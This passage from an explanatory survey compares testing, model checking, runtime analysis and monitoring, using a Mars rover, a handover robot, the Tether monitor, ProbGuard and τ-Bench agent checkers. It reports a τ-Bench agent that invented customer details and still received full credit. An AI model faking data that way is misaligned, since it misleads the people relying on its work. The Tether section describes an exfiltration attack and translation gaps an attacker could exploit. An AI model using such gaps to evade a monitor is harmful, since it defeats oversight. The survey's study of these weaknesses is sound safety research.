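| Tool has a fault | Weakened by faults in the translator, prover or solver | Weakened by a faulty simulator, failure detector or calculation | Weakened by a faulty failure detector or calculation |
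| Execution departs from the plan | Weakened unless the check includes the program that carries out the plan | Weakened unless the simulation includes that program | Avoided if the same program and equipment carry out the plan in real use |

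## Do the regimes find the same faults, and how can they be combined?

Researchers who applied several methods to one system found that each missed faults that another caught. Some misses came from the method itself and others from mistakes in the models or rules, so anyone combining methods has to choose them carefully.

### Four teams and a Mars rover

NASA's Ames Research Center wrote a program that carries out plans aboard K9, an experimental Mars rover. Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software*, describe an experiment, published in 2004, in which four teams of two people searched this program for faults. Each team used one method:

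- **Testing:** run the program on sample plans and compare its behaviour with what the plans prescribe.
- **Runtime analysis:** run the program too, but use tools that examine each run for signs of faults that other runs might trigger.
- **Model checking:** explore the different orders in which the program's threads, the parts that run at the same time, could act.
- **Static analysis:** examine the code without running it.

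The organisers took 12 real faults from the program's development records and put them back into the code. They used one as a training example and another was unreachable, which left ten for the comparison. The teams received three versions of the program and had 16 hours for each. The static analysis team worked on a different translation of the code and looked for other kinds of errors, so the organisers couldn't compare its results with those of the other teams.

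Model checking did better than testing on every kind of fault, and runtime analysis did best on faults in how the program followed its plans. The table shows four of the ten faults. In a data race, two threads use the same variable at the same time and at least one of them changes it.

| Fault | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple deadlock | Found | Found | Found |
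| Subtler deadlock | Missed | Found | Found |
| Deadlock over a signal | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race | Missed | Found in every version | Found only in the last version |

The runtime analysis tool records the order in which threads take locks. If one thread takes lock A and then lock B, while another takes B and then A, each could end up holding one lock and waiting for the other. The tool can detect this risk from a single run in which nothing goes wrong. But it can't detect a thread that waits for a signal that never comes, which is how Remote Agent failed in space.

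The testers also missed two faults that only malformed plans trigger. They had set out to write such plans, but didn't try all the combinations.

The results were very different for faults that nobody had planted. The teams reported 18 of these. Testing and runtime analysis found nearly all of them, and the faults each method found were mostly different from the other's. Model checking found only two, each of which another team also found. The organisers couldn't always tell whether two reports described the same fault, so the true total may be lower than 18.

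None of the teams proved the program correct. The model checking team began with an abstraction in which the clock could show any time. It spent hours on a spurious counterexample, then switched to a more realistic clock that left out some possible timings. This reduced false alarms, but a search that found no faults would no longer have covered every run.

With two people per method, the participants' skills may explain some of the differences. The planted faults should have favoured testing, since developers had already found all of them during ordinary work.

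### A robot that hands over a table leg

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, checked a handover task in three ways. A robot picks up a table leg, holds it out to a person, and lets go once its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. At least 95% of handovers had to succeed for the robot to be used in a factory.

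The model checker PRISM computed a success rate of almost 100%. 80 of 100 handovers succeeded in a simulator, and 88 of 100 succeeded with the real robot and ten volunteers.

The researchers traced the disagreement to several mistakes:

- **Dropped objects.** The simulated robot dropped the leg in about 20% of runs, while the formal model didn't include dropping at all. In a separate test, the real robot dropped it 3 times in 100.
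- **Sensor errors.** In the formal model, a sensor that gave a wrong reading could simply try again, so the handover almost always succeeded in the end. The researchers had measured how often a sensor error spoiled a whole handover. Once they allowed each sensor only one reading and used the measured rates, the model's success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding a 2% chance of dropping the leg lowered it to 88.2%.
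- **A software crash.** In one of 500 runs of the corrected simulator, the control program crashed because its motion planner didn't respond in time. At that rate, 100 physical trials would miss the crash with probability 82%. Adding it to the formal model gave 88.0%.

The corrected simulator's success rate was 87.8%, so all three methods now agreed. The researchers had adjusted both the model and the simulator to match failure rates from the physical experiments, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. The earlier disagreements were more useful, because they helped the researchers find specific errors. If the researchers had used only the first formal model, they would have approved the robot for the factory. The physical trials rule out approval, because 88 successes in 100 give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval of about 80% to 94%, assuming the handovers were independent.

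Another disagreement exposed a badly written rule. The robot had to hand over the leg whenever the person was ready. The simulator's checking program counted the person as ready only when the sensors reported it, so it could not catch failures that occurred because the sensors missed that the person was ready. All 446 relevant runs passed. In the physical trials, observers judged readiness by watching the person, and the robot failed in 10 of 98 cases.

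The robot also had to start at a restricted speed, and it broke this rule in 20 of 98 physical trials and 63 of 500 simulated ones. The formal model didn't include speed, so PRISM couldn't check the rule.

### Searching for faults before attempting a proof

If a plan may be unsafe, it makes sense to look for a violation before trying to prove that there is none. For the drone's original plan, a bounded search of 16 steps finds a counterexample, which proves the plan unsafe. Someone who started by attempting a safety proof could try one invariant after another without learning that none can work.

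Sampling can serve the same purpose. The original plan fails on 3.5% of flights, so 100 simulated flights have a 97% chance of including at least one failure. Brat and colleagues similarly recommend running runtime analysis early on new code, because it needs little preparation and gave almost no false alarms.

A proof is just as strong after a bounded search for faults as without one, because it doesn't depend on how anyone chose the plan. With k-induction, a bounded search that finds no faults also serves as the base case of the proof. However, if the planner has revised the plan in response to failures, the final statistical test needs fresh conditions.

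### A proved core with sampling for the rest

Another combination is to prove the safety property and use sampling for everything else. For the guarded drone, the proof that the battery never falls below 10 makes no assumption about how often attempts fail. Sampling can then estimate how often the drone lands early, which happens on about 3.5% of flights. If the simulator's failure rate is wrong, the company will misjudge how many parcels arrive, but the battery limit still holds. With fail-safe trajectories for automated cars, engineers can likewise verify the safety mechanism and only test the planner.

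Sometimes the core itself depends on a part that nobody can prove correct, as in Tether, a monitor built by Sistla and colleagues. Suppose an agent may upload a report but not a confidential list of servers. The agent uploads the report, copies the server list into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. The monitor has to allow the first upload and block the second.

Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's calls to the operating system and translates them into abstract actions, such as "copy" or "upload". The copy action gives the report file the label "sensitive", and a rule forbids uploading sensitive files. Tether applies the changes if the rules permit everything the command did, and discards them otherwise.

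Tether's developers wrote its rule engine in Lean and proved several properties, including that a blocked action leaves the recorded labels unchanged. Users can also prove properties of their own rules, such as that no network access follows the reading of a sensitive file. But there is no proof that Tether always translates operating system calls correctly, because these calls don't fully show where a program sends its data. The developers made the translation cautious and tested it by fuzzing.

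Tether blocked every attack within its scope on two benchmarks with 344 recorded attacks in total. The scope excludes attacks that work through something Tether can't trace, such as a database, and attacks that break no information-flow rule. Even if all 344 attacks had been in scope, the clean record would rule out only miss rates above 0.9%, and only for similar attacks. An attacker who knows how the translation works can look for a case it gets wrong.

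### Measuring how often a proof's assumptions fail

Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe as long as certain assumptions hold. A violation can then occur only if at least one assumption fails, and a tester can measure how often the assumptions fail.

The guarded drone's proof assumes that no attempt uses more than 6 units of battery. The guard also needs a battery gauge that never reads too high. Suppose the first assumption fails on at most 0.1% of flights and the second on at most 0.05%. Then

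P(violation) ≤ 0.001 + 0.0005 = 0.0015.

The sum is valid even if cold weather tends to cause both problems at once, because overlap only lowers the true probability. Multiplying the two rates would be wrong, since either problem alone may be enough to cause a violation.

The two tests' chances of error also add up. To support each of these limits at 95% confidence, the operator needs 2,995 flights without excessive battery use and 5,990 without a gauge error. Each test has up to a 5% chance of passing when the true rate is at or above its limit, so the operator can have only 90% confidence in the sum of the limits. For 95% confidence overall, each test needs 97.5%, which takes 3,688 and 7,376 flights without the respective fault.

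Testing the plan directly would take only about 2,000 flights without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.0015. The indirect method can still save work, because the operator can use records from every flight of the same drone in similar conditions, whichever plan it was following. The same records then support every plan that relies on the same assumptions.

Another way to combine measurement with exact computation is to put measured failure rates into the formal model, as Webster and colleagues did. PRISM printed the resulting success rate to 16 decimal places. But one of the inputs, the pressure sensor's failure rate, came from 7 failures in 98 handovers. The true rate could be between about 3% and 14%, so even the second digit of the result is uncertain.

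### Exact checks inside a sampled test

Some requirements have one probability inside another. In an example from Younes and colleagues, a robot crosses a grid while a janitor wanders around and sometimes blocks its way. With a probability of at least 0.9, the robot must reach the far corner in time and, at every point before then, have at least a 0.5 probability of contacting its base station soon.

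Sampling alone would require a separate test of the inner condition in every state the robot passes through. If each test is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, about 40% of 50-state runs would contain at least one wrong verdict, so the outer test would count some runs wrongly.

Younes and colleagues instead compute the inner probability exactly for all states before sampling starts. The sampler then only has to look up whether the states in each run satisfy the condition. Because the inner verdicts are exact, apart from a small numerical error, the outer test keeps its stated error rates. However, the exact part has to store numbers for every state, which limited the method to about 23 million states in 700 MB.

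A simpler version applies an exact rule to each sampled run, as statistical model checking does. The rule must cover safety as well as success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks simulated robot runs against rules in temporal logic. Robot policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of runs.

After the rover experiment, the NASA researchers combined model checking with testing. A model checker generates every plan structure up to a certain size, along with formulas that describe how the rover should carry out each plan. The rover's program then runs the plans while a monitor checks those formulas. This covers the malformed plans that the testers had missed, although each run still covers only one order in which the program's threads can execute.

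### Monitoring what nobody could settle beforehand

Some questions are still open when a plan starts, such as whether an assumption will fail later or whether a language model will depart from its verified plan, as one did in *Soteria*'s experiments. A monitor checks only the current run, so it doesn't have to cover every possibility. But by the time it detects a problem, there may no longer be a safe way out.

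*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by predicting violations. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The program describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From recorded runs, it estimates how often one combination of facts leads to another. During a task, it computes the probability that the robot will stay safe, given its current state, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

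The table shows the results for a household agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old language model. The program either stopped the agent or warned it and let it choose again.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
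| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe behaviour, but it also prevented most useful work. Warnings preserved far more of the useful work but allowed more than five times as much unsafe behaviour. The better choice depends on how serious the harm could be. A warning may be enough if a robot might break a plate, but not if it might start a fire.

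In simulated driving with the threshold at 0.3, the program raised no false alarms in safe traffic and warned of every violation in seven test scenarios. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and the shortest was too late to be useful to a car. At 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the program also raised a false alarm in every safe case.

The predicted probabilities come with no guarantee, because Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. Estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1 at 95% confidence would have taken 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving scenarios. A stronger guarantee for the household tasks would have taken 530 to about 100,000 runs. More runs wouldn't correct a model that leaves out something important. If the chosen facts don't include whether someone has just called the robot to the front door, the program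 computes the same risk either way.

### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on τ-Bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Before each action, a language model checked whether the action followed the company's rules. If it didn't, the agent had to propose another. These checks blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

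The result seems to suggest that blocking ruined the agents' work, but the agents did no better without it.

| Tasks completed safely | No checker | Checker without the company's rules | Checker with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, airline | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, retail | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

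Both models are small, and the agents completed at most 29% of the tasks even when the experimenters ignored violations. The checker was the same language model as the agent rather than a formal monitor, and it often missed invented customer details. In one retail task without a checker, a customer declined to give identifying information, so the agent entered "John Doe" and the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent received full credit. gpt-oss-20b used invented details in 93.7% of all its retail runs, with and without a checker, so the 94% interception rate can't mean that few violations got through.

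After three rejections in a row, the experiment let the agent's last proposal through. This happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs with a checker, and ending those runs instead would have changed one result. The agents' inability to find a permitted alternative mattered much more.

Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this finding as very low because it comes from one unreplicated study. Results with stronger models also differ greatly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests tool-using agents on other tasks, and its best combination of model and software met every required condition in 67.2% of cases. On airline and retail tasks like those in τ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 with *Soteria* completed about 90% without breaking a rule. *Soteria* also blocks forbidden calls, but it gives the agent a plan that includes the required steps, so the agent has a permitted way to finish.
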